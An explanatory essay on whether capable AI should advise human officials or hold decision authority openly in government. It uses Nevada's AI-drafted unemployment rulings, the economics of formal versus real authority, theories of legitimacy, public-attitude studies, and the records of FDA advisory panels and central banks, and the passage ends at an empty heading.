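# Should capable AI advise through human officials or hold authority openly?

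## Advice, authority and the official in between

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare a growing share of their decisions about people, from food aid to unemployment pay. This raises the question of how much power the AI should have over those decisions. A government can have the AI advise a *human intermediary*, an official who makes the decision in their own name and answers for it, or give the AI *visible authority* by publicly naming it as the decision-maker. Similar questions arose in economics, law and political theory before AI, because ministers, judges and company directors have long signed decisions that better-informed people prepared for them.

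US welfare agencies are turning to AI to handle a growing workload. From 2027, Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes) and food stamps (SNAP) will apply stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often. Some states are giving part of the extra work to AI, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed state agencies experimenting with AI, including one that claims its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules.

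### A refused claim in Nevada

When Nevada's employment department denies an unemployment claim, the claimant can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears evidence from all sides and rules in writing. In early 2026 the department was preparing to add a Google AI system to this process. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a procedure in which the AI reviews the hearing material, checks it against Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign.

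Suppose the advice in one such draft is to refuse the claim because the claimant left her job without good cause. This is a *recommendation*, advice that names the action to take. A *risk score*, by contrast, is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, such as the claim being fraudulent, without naming an action. The referee can sign the refusal or *override* the recommendation by granting the claim. Either way, the referee holds *formal authority*, the legal right to make the decision. Whether the referee also has *real authority*, effective control over the outcome, depends on what happens between opening the draft and signing it.

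Officials told The Nevada Independent that the AI can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds ten to thirty, whereas the work without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. In a complicated appeal, the referee may therefore spend half an hour checking reasoning that would have taken a person several hours. The contract requires the AI's decisions to be correct 90% of the time, as judged by state workers. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the department's director says it has fixed these faults. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the referee's remaining job as verifying the findings and the sections of law behind them.

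A referee may do that job badly for more than one reason. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, and experimenters have found it in doctors as well as officials. *Rubber-stamping* is approving advice without the scrutiny that could have led to refusal. Even an unbiased referee may do it to get through the day's files. State Senator Skip Daly, a critic of the Nevada project, described how scrutiny lapses: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." An agency can check for this by putting a *planted error*, a deliberately wrong recommendation, into an official's caseload and seeing whether the official catches it. The agency corrects the error before it takes effect.

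The important thing for the claimant is *contestability*, the practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada district court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Once the referee signs the AI's draft, the court owes it a deference that it would not owe to the software's output alone, which makes the decision harder to change.

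### Why the better-informed party tends to win

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose among several projects that look alike at the outset. Each can spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. The subordinate then recommends one, and the boss may always overrule. If the boss has informed herself, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves the recommendation because a blind choice could be disastrous, while the subordinate's favourite will probably do her some good. In that case the subordinate has in effect made the decision, despite having no right to make it.

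In symbols, the boss expects

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value of her best project, *E* the chance that she informs herself, *e* the chance that the subordinate is informed, *α* the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) the cost of her own effort.

Suppose the Nevada referee receives an AI draft ruling in every case, and the draft is right nine times in ten. A correct ruling scores 100 points and a wrong one scores zero. Signing the draft unread then averages 90 points, and overruling it unread averages 10. Studying the file until the answer is certain scores 100, minus a deduction for the time it takes. If that deduction is 15 points because other claimants are waiting, the result is 85. The referee therefore does best to sign unread in every such case, and the AI ends up deciding all of them. If the draft were right only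 seven times in ten, signing unread would average 70 points, and the referee would study the file.

In the original model *α* measures how far the two parties' interests agree, so using it for accuracy stretches the model a little. The result in the example also depends heavily on how much a mistake counts. If a wrong ruling counts as a loss of 100 instead of zero, the score for signing unread falls to 80 points and checking becomes the better choice again. A referee who never hears about wrongly refused claimants has no reason to count mistakes as losses. An agency can therefore do more than urge officials to check. It can make missed errors matter to them, or reduce the effort that checking takes.

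In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload and urgency both raise the subordinate's real authority, because a boss with too many files or too little time makes only a cursory check. Even an uninformed boss keeps some leverage if the subordinate can supply evidence that is quick to verify, because the boss can withhold approval until that evidence rules out the worst option. For example, a referee has this leverage when a draft can cite the page of a payslip that shows the claimant's earnings, but not when it merely states them.

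Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the distinction to human control of AI. They also noted that when a system acts strategically, its incentive to share information with a human may depend on how much the human already knows.

### From no AI to an AI in office

Researchers often sort public-sector AI by whether it suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) objects that a system that "suggests" could produce either a single risk score or paragraphs of text. These outputs leave an official with very different work, so a designer needs a finer scale.

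| Arrangement | What the AI supplies | What the official still does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Establishes the facts, applies the rules, decides and writes the reasons |
| Risk score only | An estimate of how likely an outcome is | Judges what the number means for this person and chooses the action |
| Recommendation | A named action | Accepts or overrides it and gives reasons |
| Finished draft for signature | A complete decision, with findings, law and reasons | Checks, edits or rejects the text, then signs |
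| AI decision with appeal to a person | A decision that takes effect at once | Reconsiders the cases that people appeal |
| AI holding a named office | Decisions in the AI's own name | Sets the limits of the office, supervises it and can end it |

By its own account, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2025) belongs at the top of the table. It told a member of the public that it uses no AI to make decisions about benefits, only simple rules-based automation for some parts of the system. Michigan is harder to place. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state's AI tool helps employees go through food-aid cases line by line before the money goes out. Such a tool checks the official's work, which reverses the usual order, but an official who always accepts its corrections has still handed over real authority.

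An official has the same legal right to refuse a finished draft as to refuse a recommendation, but refusing a draft takes more work because the official needs a new decision to replace it as well as a reason. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues on this ground that the power to draft is in practice the power to frame the options. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) offers a usable test of whether approval is substantive, though it was written for research teams. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or send it to someone more senior.

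An appeal-only arrangement also shifts formal authority, because the AI's decision stands unless someone objects. Claimants, rather than officials, have to find the errors, and mistakes survive wherever people lack the time or knowledge to appeal. The last row now has a real example, since Albania has appointed a virtual minister, but a title doesn't always confer authority. The United Arab Emirates' AI cabinet member has only an advisory seat, so it belongs with the recommendations.

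An agency's internal rules can shift an arrangement from advice towards authority without anyone announcing it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that machine outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules even though the system doesn't hold authority as a human office-holder does. If an agency makes officials justify every override in writing but requires nothing when they agree, the system's recommendations will soon work much like orders.

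### Who decides, who appears to decide, who answers

A signature shows who holds formal authority, but not who controls the outcome, who the public thinks is in charge, or who must answer for a wrong decision. People debating AI in government often treat these as one question.

In Nevada, the named decision-maker can easily differ from the actual one. The claimant sees a ruling in a referee's name, but the AI may have settled its content. The state does not need the claimant's consent to use the AI, and State Senator Dina Neal objects that the arrangement contracts away citizens' rights "without their knowledge". Conversely, a government could name an AI as the head of an office while the staff went on making the choices, and citizens would then direct their complaints about the staff's decisions at the AI.

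Rystrøm and colleagues describe accountability as the requirement that a public act belong to some actor who can answer for it. When AI is involved, the candidates they list are the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's division of accountability into transparency, a duty to justify oneself before some forum, and exposure to sanctions. A referee can meet all three requirements, but while a language model can produce a justification on request, any sanction has to fall on the people or organisations behind it.

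The vendor also shapes the AI's advice, which is easy to overlook. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared versions of an open-weight model before and after the training developers use to fit a model to chosen values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. The study tested business decisions, so the size of the effect may differ in welfare cases. But in both, an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits another company has already set, and its managers stay responsible for choices they only partly control. *Accountability laundering* means using this gap between responsibility and control, deliberately or because it is convenient, so that the presence of an adviser or a signatory lets everyone who shaped a decision avoid answering for it.

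*Legitimacy*, a decision-maker's right to rule, is separate from all of these. *Perceived legitimacy* is the public's belief in that right, which may be mistaken. A decision-maker can be correct and have neither. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they are entitled to give orders. An AI that decided every unemployment claim correctly would still need some other basis for its authority over claimants, such as a statute they helped make.

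### When the adviser is often better

In late 2026 a capable AI adviser is a general-purpose system that can read a whole file, find the relevant rules, analyse the evidence and write a reasoned decision, often more accurately than the official who receives it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives a 2025 measure of this gap, based on difficult food-stamp questions put to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without help answered 49% correctly, while a real chatbot built for such caseworkers scored 85% on the study's questions.

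Good advice did not close that gap. Caseworkers who saw suggestions that were 96 to 100% accurate reached only about 76% accuracy, because they often passed over correct answers. They also followed wrong suggestions, which cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits and do not rule on claims. Government eligibility staff have more training in the rules, so the gap in a benefits office may be narrower.

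When an AI adviser is less capable, the official's role is easy to justify because the official's corrections improve decisions and keep a person in charge. Once the AI is usually right, a careless override is more likely to do harm than good. The case for keeping the official then depends more on legitimacy, contestability and accountability, and on the official's ability to identify the cases where the AI is wrong.

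That ability takes effort, and a good adviser discourages effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a human working beside an AI. It finds that the human's effort falls as the AI improves, but falls more slowly if the human keeps the right to decide. In a simple version of the model, with an AI that finds the answer 90% of the time, human effort on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.1 if the AI has the final say. It is 0.28 if the human has the final say and values the AI's choice at 80% of their own. If the human values both choices equally, the difference disappears. On this account, formal authority makes officials more attentive only if they care about something that the AI may get wrong. Success in the model depends only on the organisation's goals, so a claimant's interest in being heard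 has no weight.

The strongest case for human intermediaries begins with that interest. An official acting under law can listen to an objection, change the outcome and lose their post over a bad decision. This gives claimants a reason for accepting a refusal that a machine's accuracy cannot give them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites a warning by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that automating decisions without repairing procedures may weaken citizens' reasons for accepting what agencies decide.

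The strongest case against keeping officials in between is that a better-informed AI will decide most claims and the official will just sign. The claimant then argues with someone who cannot explain the decision, the agency and the vendor use the official's signature to avoid blame, and errors go through because everyone assumes the official has checked for them. Openly naming the AI as the decision-maker would at least show people where the power lies.

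## Deciding whether a person must hold the authority

Anyone designing one of these arrangements has to decide early whether a person must hold the authority at all. Political philosophers have given several reasons why public power belongs with people, mostly with an official in mind who reads the file and reaches a view. An official who signs whatever the AI drafts has the same post and legal powers as one who does that work. For each reason, then, a designer can ask whether it requires a human who judges or only one who signs. If a signature is enough, the reason supports little more than keeping a person's name on the ruling.

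### Being right and having the right to decide

Skill alone cannot make a decision-maker legitimate, although the case for AI authority usually starts from expertise. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give an everyday example in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. Even if you invest well, care about a friend and would manage her money better than she does, you have no right to take over her accounts. Skill affects how well someone would use a power, but it doesn't explain why that person may decide for others who are equally free, which is what legitimacy concerns. Estlund makes the same point in his warning about experts and bosses.

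This argument shows that accuracy alone does not give an AI authority, but it leaves open whether an AI could hold authority on some other basis. It applies equally to people. A lawyer who knows unemployment law better than anyone else in Nevada has no power over claimants until the state appoints her as a referee.

A referee's right to decide comes from her appointment, so she has it even if she signs without reading. But she does this because the AI is usually right, so the AI decides the outcome based on its accuracy alone, which the argument rules out. The AI's developer also gains power. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that automation often gives outside companies a say in policy, and that this new relationship needs its own justification even if the agency's existing powers are legitimate.

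### The chain from voters to officials

Between private parties, consent can supply the missing right. Valid consent requires information and a reasonable alternative, but a person claiming unemployment benefits has no such alternative because she can't take her claim to a different state. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-stakes systems, so they look to democratic authorisation instead. On this view, people remain equals under a government's power if each has an equal say over who holds it.

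Erman and Furendal (2023), who distinguish regulating AI from using it to govern, describe how citizens' say reaches an individual decision. Voters authorise a parliament, which delegates power to agencies, and the agencies may delegate some of it to specialised bodies. On their account, a decision is legitimate if citizens can trace it back along this chain to themselves and the people bound by the rules work out together, as equals, what the rules are for. Erman and Furendal conclude that an AI cannot be the ultimate source of political authority, even if it would make better decisions.

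They consider the objection that voters could authorise an AI as they elect representatives. They reply that this assumes an agenda already exists, whereas citizens ought to decide the agenda collectively. This reply is not decisive, because most voters have little say in their parliament's agenda either. An electorate that chose an AI for a fixed term and could vote it out might have about as much say.

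Erman and Furendal's argument rules out an AI that sets a country's goals, but it leaves room for AI in routine agency decisions. They see no objection in principle to an agency using AI to grant or deny welfare applications within an established legal framework. They also allow that an AI might itself hold delegated power, so their argument does not exclude an AI that decides unemployment claims under a statute.

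When a referee signs an AI's decisions without reading them, the power to decide has in practice moved to a system that nobody in the chain of authority chose to empower. The chain is still formally intact, since the legislature empowered the department and the department appointed her. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks for an audit trail that shows who made a decision and who authorised them, "all the way back to the sovereign authority of we the people". Signing unread decisions breaks that trail, because the person named did not make the decision. Citizens could follow the trail more easily if a statute openly gave an AI the authority to decide the same class of claims.

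### Reasons that citizens can check

Lazar's main argument is that those who govern must be able to explain how they reached a decision and who made it. Lazar reasons that when some people have power over others, they threaten the others' freedom, equal standing and control over their shared life. Rules that limit the power, together with authorisation by those subject to it, can repair the damage, but only if people can tell that both are in place.

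Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 special litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. No one can establish that she holds the office, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

On this account, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the person affected. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to follow these explanations, but an agency need not explain every decision as long as it can do so when asked. The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari reach a similar position, starting from the opacity of machine learning. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on their work for the requirement that a public authority connect each outcome to the facts and the rules in a way the affected person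 can understand.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. A patient would rather have a treatment that works better for unknown reasons than a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that clinical trials can verify a treatment, that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients usually have the same interests. Government predictions often lack all three safeguards. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

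Another objection is that people can't truly explain their decisions either, and make up reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that citizens need to know which rules and evidence an official used, and whether the official treated similar cases alike, but not the official's private motives. This is a good answer, but it also supports the case for letting AI hold authority. If a record of procedure is enough for a person, it should be enough for a machine, and Lazar accepts that automated decisions could in principle meet the same demands.

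The duty to give reasons therefore requires a true account of how the state reached its decision, but not a human judge. An official who rubber-stamps the decision cannot give that account. The referee who signs an AI's draft as her own gives the claimant a readable ruling, but the claimant does not learn how the AI weighed the case or that the referee never weighed it. An openly named AI with a good record of its rules and evidence would come closer to meeting Lazar's standard.

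### Someone who can be removed or punished

Public administrations keep officials faithful to the law partly through rewards and penalties. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain that these work because officials value their rank, income and limited time, and do not want to spend any of that time in jail. Accountability requires someone who responds to penalties in this way. An AI does not, so they conclude that every line of responsibility must run through people who answer to elected politicians. They call arrangements in which responsibility is lost "ethics sinks", and they blame the people who design the institution and its software, not AI as such.

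Lazar treats the power to replace those who govern as one condition of legitimacy. This condition does not require a human decision-maker, because an agency can replace an AI by switching it off or changing vendor, though that becomes difficult once the staff who knew the work have left. Punishment does require a person, or at least a company, with something to lose.

The threat of dismissal improves decisions only if the official had a fair chance of doing better. A referee with ten minutes to check a long ruling may lose her job over an error she had little chance of finding. Schmitz and Bryson accordingly require that people who work with an AI be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. A signature alone looks like accountability because an agency can dismiss an official who only signs decisions as easily as one who judges the facts conscientiously.

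The official may equally well face no penalty. Schmitz and Bryson describe an old bargain in public service, in which officials give up much of their discretion and in return take little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. If the agency's rules favour accepting the AI's recommendation, an official who always accepts it has complied. The agency could then punish her but has no reason to, so the argument from punishment fails.

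Schmitz and Bryson also give a reason to have human officials who do more than sign what an AI drafts. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, and that some will question an instruction or blow the whistle. An agency loses this protection if its officials all sign what one model drafts, however many officials it employs. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* makes a related distinction about courts. It is open to independent judges choosing their own AI tools, but raises concern about a single company's product spreading through the whole judiciary.

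### Raz's test for authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority has to serve the people under it. The central condition is that a person will act better on the reasons she already has if she follows the authority than if she relies on her own judgement. The matter must also be one where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. When both conditions hold, the authority's directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh.

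Neither condition requires the authority to be human. Someone who wants to pay the tax she owes may well do so more reliably by following a competent AI's assessment than by reading the tax code herself. The theory fits a refused benefit claim less well, because the ruling mainly settles what the state will do for the claimant rather than guiding her conduct.

Raz's reasoning also applies to the official who receives the advice. The Los Angeles caseworkers who saw near-perfect suggestions would have scored higher by copying every one. When advice is that good, the service conception supports something close to rubber-stamping. Independent judgement would then make the average decision worse, so the service conception conflicts directly with the reasons for keeping a human who judges. A designer who insists on independent judgement has to explain how it benefits claimants, such as by giving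 them a hearing from someone who can be moved by what they say, or by protecting them in the rare cases where the AI goes badly wrong.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. This eases the conflict a little, because an accurate AI is a theoretical authority for the referee. Its draft is good evidence that the claim should fail, but it is not an order to refuse the claim. The paper also notes that legal authority always depends on a legal rule that confers it. So even an AI that passed Raz's test would need legislation before it could bind anyone.

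Raz's critics add further limits:

- Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the theory over its condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Published error rates would help an AI to meet that condition, and a vendor's secrecy would make it harder.
- *The Role of Authority* argues that being able to play an authority's role is not enough to make someone an authority. A barrister who would make a better judge than the one on the bench still cannot pass sentence.
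- *Against Deference to Authority* accepts Raz's aim of better outcomes but argues that an automatic habit of obeying, which people can still break, is likely to serve it better than full deference.

The idea of a breakable habit was meant for citizens and the state, but it suits the referee well. She would accept drafts by default and stop when something looked wrong. On an ordinary day, an observer could not distinguish her from a colleague who signs everything.

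### The magical decision box

Few writers have defended rule by AI at length. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, does so with a thought experiment. A society discovers a box that takes in goals and constraints and gives back policies. Rigorous tests show that it outperforms human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra's argument for using such a box, or an AI like it, has three premises:

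1. Politics exists first of all to find a society's fundamental values, and people should judge policies by those values.
2. Society should implement the policies that come out best.
3. In certain scientific, technical and economic areas, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

Sætra's defence concludes that AI should have the power to make policy in certain areas. He calls the defence shallow because it sets aside bias, privacy and liberty, and he treats its third premise as a supposition about the future. He then answers five objections.

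| Objection | Sætra's answer |
|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics | Few do much of it now, and they would still debate society's values |
| People will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it | They can set its goals and help to design its algorithms |
| Computers should not decide matters that affect people's wellbeing | Taken literally, this would ban self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
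| People cannot understand how the AI decides | Politicians already rely on experts they cannot follow, and can judge by results |
| Nobody is clearly accountable | The producers could be liable, or a human council could oversee the AI |

He also requires backup systems, people who monitor the AI and can scale it back, and democratic control over its goals. His scheme doesn't need an official to sign each decision, because people oversee the AI by choosing its aims and checking its performance.

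His comparison with human experts is fair, since ministers do approve plans they could not have drawn up. Judging by results is less reliable, because a benefits agency may never hear from people it wrongly refused, and its figures would then make its decisions look better than they were.

The division between values and technique also causes problems, since Sætra himself grants that technical questions are political. Somebody has to decide how many valid claims an unemployment system may refuse to stop one fraudulent payment. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a similar choice in predicting reoffending, how to weigh wrongly detaining people against wrongly releasing them, and they expect reasonable people to disagree. A council that told the AI only to "pay the right people" would leave the choice about unemployment claims to the AI or its developer.

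The objection about participation, as Sætra words it, concerns perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people will *deem* a government legitimate. A system could win everyone's approval and still lack the chain of authorisation that Erman and Furendal require, so the answer in the table does not address their argument. Sætra has since moved some way towards the other side. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it, and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI.

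### What people will accept

Surveys and experiments mostly find that people consider AI more legitimate as an adviser than as the decision-maker. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich. Participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers overall. They rated it higher when it supported people than when it replaced them, and consistently rated fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. The experiment predates today's chatbots, and because it compared supporting people with replacing them, it provides little evidence about an AI that shares the decision on equal terms. The review also reports a 2020 survey covering 142 countries that found a divide in attitudes between East and West.

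In a larger and more recent experiment, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*) studied what people feel they lose when AI does officials' work. They analysed responses from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, from an online panel balanced by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short scenarios, about tax, welfare benefits and bail. In each, either officials did the work as they do now or AI did it with clear benefits. Some of the AI versions added a paragraph on one risk: that the state would come to depend on the system, that people could not properly contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it worked.

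When the scenario included only benefits, AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also made people feel they were losing control over government decisions, and that feeling was much stronger when the scenario included a risk.

| What participants read | Perceived loss of control (scale of 1 to 7) | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 | Baseline |
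| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus dependence on AI | 5.43 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus decisions that are hard to contest | 5.36 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus opacity | 5.43 | 0.88 |

All three risk paragraphs also lowered trust below the level for human officials, and 65.6% to 70.5% of their readers wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success," in which efficiency wins support at first but people withdraw it as they learn what delegation involves.

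The experiment compared services run by officials with services run by AI, so it does not show how people would react to an official who takes AI advice. The human version also had no matching paragraph about the risks of human administration, such as backlogs or inconsistent rulings, so some of the drop may be a reaction to reading bad news about government of any kind.

The German result gives a government a reason to present its AI as an adviser. But participants in such studies rate a description, and "AI supports, a human decides" describes officials who rubber-stamp the AI's advice as well as it describes officials who review it carefully. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* mentions a Polish employment system whose recommendations staff are supposed to review, though they question fewer than 1% of them. That figure alone does not prove carelessness,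 because very accurate advice would deserve few challenges. Still, a jobseeker who accepts the system because a clerk decides may be relying on scrutiny that rarely happens.

This is one way perceived legitimacy can exceed actual legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt give others. People become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of daily life, and automated decisions seem objective, which people can mistake for a right to make them. Volkswagen and Enron also had good reputations until their misconduct became public.

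The public can also reject an AI system that meets theorists' standards of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* uses social media to show that people can revolt against a useful system over who gave it the power to set the rules. Suppose a legislature gave an AI a narrow mandate over simple benefit claims, published its rules and let people appeal to a human. That arrangement could satisfy Erman and Furendal and meet most of Lazar's requirements. Many citizens might still feel that they had lost control, as the British participants did even when they had read only about AI's benefits.

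## What expert agencies show about acting on unelected advice

Rulers have long relied on better-informed subordinates, as emperors did on their chancellors, but modern expert agencies have left much better records of how this works. Some experts only advise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, asks panels of outside specialists whether it should approve a drug, then makes its own decision. Other experts hold formal authority, as those at independent central banks do over interest rates. An FDA panel is in a similar position to an AI that advises a human official, while a central bank is closer to an AI that holds authority openly.

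### How often the FDA follows its panels

The FDA's advisory committees consist mainly of doctors and scientists from outside the agency, along with patient, consumer and industry representatives. The agency does not have to consult them, and their votes do not bind it. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes held between 2010 and 2021 with the agency's subsequent actions, which matched the votes in 88% of cases. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 97% of the new drugs that a panel supported and 33% of those that a panel opposed.

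On these figures the FDA looks more lenient than its advisers, but *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found the opposite for an earlier period, 2008 to 2015. When the agency and its panels disagreed, the agency was less likely to approve new products. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* reports that the FDA departed from the advice in 22% of the cases in that study and was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those.

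Much of the contradiction arises because the earlier study followed each vote for only a year. At that point in Daval and colleagues' data, 22 drugs still lacked approval despite a panel's support, while only eight had approval despite a panel's opposition, which is close to the earlier result. Over the following years, the FDA approved most of the 22 and more of the drugs that panels had opposed, though new evidence may have emerged by then. Officials can therefore depart from advice by waiting, and an agency that counts only final outcomes will miss this.

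A match rate of 88% also doesn't show who had real authority. The panels may persuade the FDA, or they may correctly predict what it already meant to do. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may set up a panel to favour the result it wants. Some evidence counts against this last explanation. About half the members who took part between 2017 and 2021 were temporary, and if the FDA were choosing them for their likely votes, their advice should match its decisions unusually often. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found a match rate of 87.5% for temporary members and 80.7% for permanent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, if a Nevada referee signs 88 of every 100 AI drafts, she may be deferring to the AI or may have reached the same answers herself.

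The FDA can disagree with its advisers because it is well informed. It does its own scientific reviews and can take months over a decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it would be the boss who has studied the projects. If an agency wants its officials to depart from an AI's advice when they should, it will have to give them similar independent knowledge of the case.

### What makes a departure visible

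In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisory panel had voted almost unanimously against it. The decision caused an uproar, largely because federal law requires these panels to meet in public, so people knew what the advisers had recommended.

The record is even clearer for camizestrant, an AstraZeneca breast cancer drug that an FDA advisory panel discussed on 30 April 2026. Someone who attended the meeting certified its minutes (FDA, 2026). Fierce Pharma's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote* reports that the panel voted six to three against the drug and that the agency then delayed its decision so it could review further analyses. The agency announced an accelerated approval on 4 September (FDA, 2026), which Free Press Journal's *AstraZeneca’s Breast Cancer Drug Etcamah Gets US FDA Approval* reported alongside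 the panel's earlier rejection. Anyone who thinks the approval was a mistake can identify the advice, the agency that departed from it and the new material the agency considered before doing so.

Published reasons are useful, but they come later than a public meeting. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, called panels on individual drugs redundant because the agency had begun publishing its rejection letters. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, who disagreed because a letter explains a decision already made, while a meeting invites outsiders to comment when they can still affect it. A person claiming a benefit has the same reason to want to see the AI's draft refusal before the official signs it.

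The weakness of this arrangement is that the FDA chooses when to ask for advice. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted only seven in 2025, and that the agency went against the panel in three of them. The FDA was seeking little advice in public, but seven meetings are too few to show that it had become more willing to reject that advice. Tidmarsh denied planning to abandon the panels, and the health department said it would convene them case by case, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. Yet BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) reports that no panel on a drug application met between July 2025 and the camizestrant meeting.

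AI advice makes this problem worse. Convening a panel takes months of preparation, and outsiders notice it. An official can ask an AI the same question ten times in private and keep the answer they prefer. Publishing the advice would protect the public only if the agency also had to consult the AI at a fixed point in every case and record each query.

When advice is due on a fixed timetable, people notice if it is missing. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is a fiscal council, a body of economists that checks the government's budget plans. It has no say over taxes or spending, but its forecast normally appears alongside the budget. When the finance minister Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast, the omission was obvious. Investors sold government bonds and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks, although the tax cuts had also alarmed investors.

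### Experts who decide in their own name

The usual case for an independent central bank is that politicians find it hard to keep a promise of low inflation. As an election approaches, a government is tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom. Employers and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without a lasting boom. Officials who cannot easily be sacked, and who stake their reputations on stable prices, can make the promise believable.

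In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. But a year earlier, Alex Cukierman and colleagues had found that legal independence was not associated with low inflation in developing countries, where how often governors lost their posts was a better predictor. A statute may give a central bank formal authority while the president keeps real authority by replacing its governors.

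Whether central bank independence *causes* low inflation is disputed. The economist Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, brings about both. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes a version of this argument in which conservative parties free the central bank to please finance. He objects that a Labour government gave the Bank its independence, and suggests that left-wing parties may have more to gain, because doubts about their handling of inflation help the right return to power. On either account, the countries that chose independence already differed from the rest, so a simple comparison may exaggerate its effect.

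Summers later had doubts too. In a 2017 exchange that Tucker quotes, he said that the commitment argument loses force when inflation is too low, and that central banks had moved closer to choices that normally belong to elected bodies. In 2022, inflation in many rich countries reached its highest rate in decades. That revived the commitment argument, but it also showed that an independent central bank can miss its target badly.

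### Tucker's conditions

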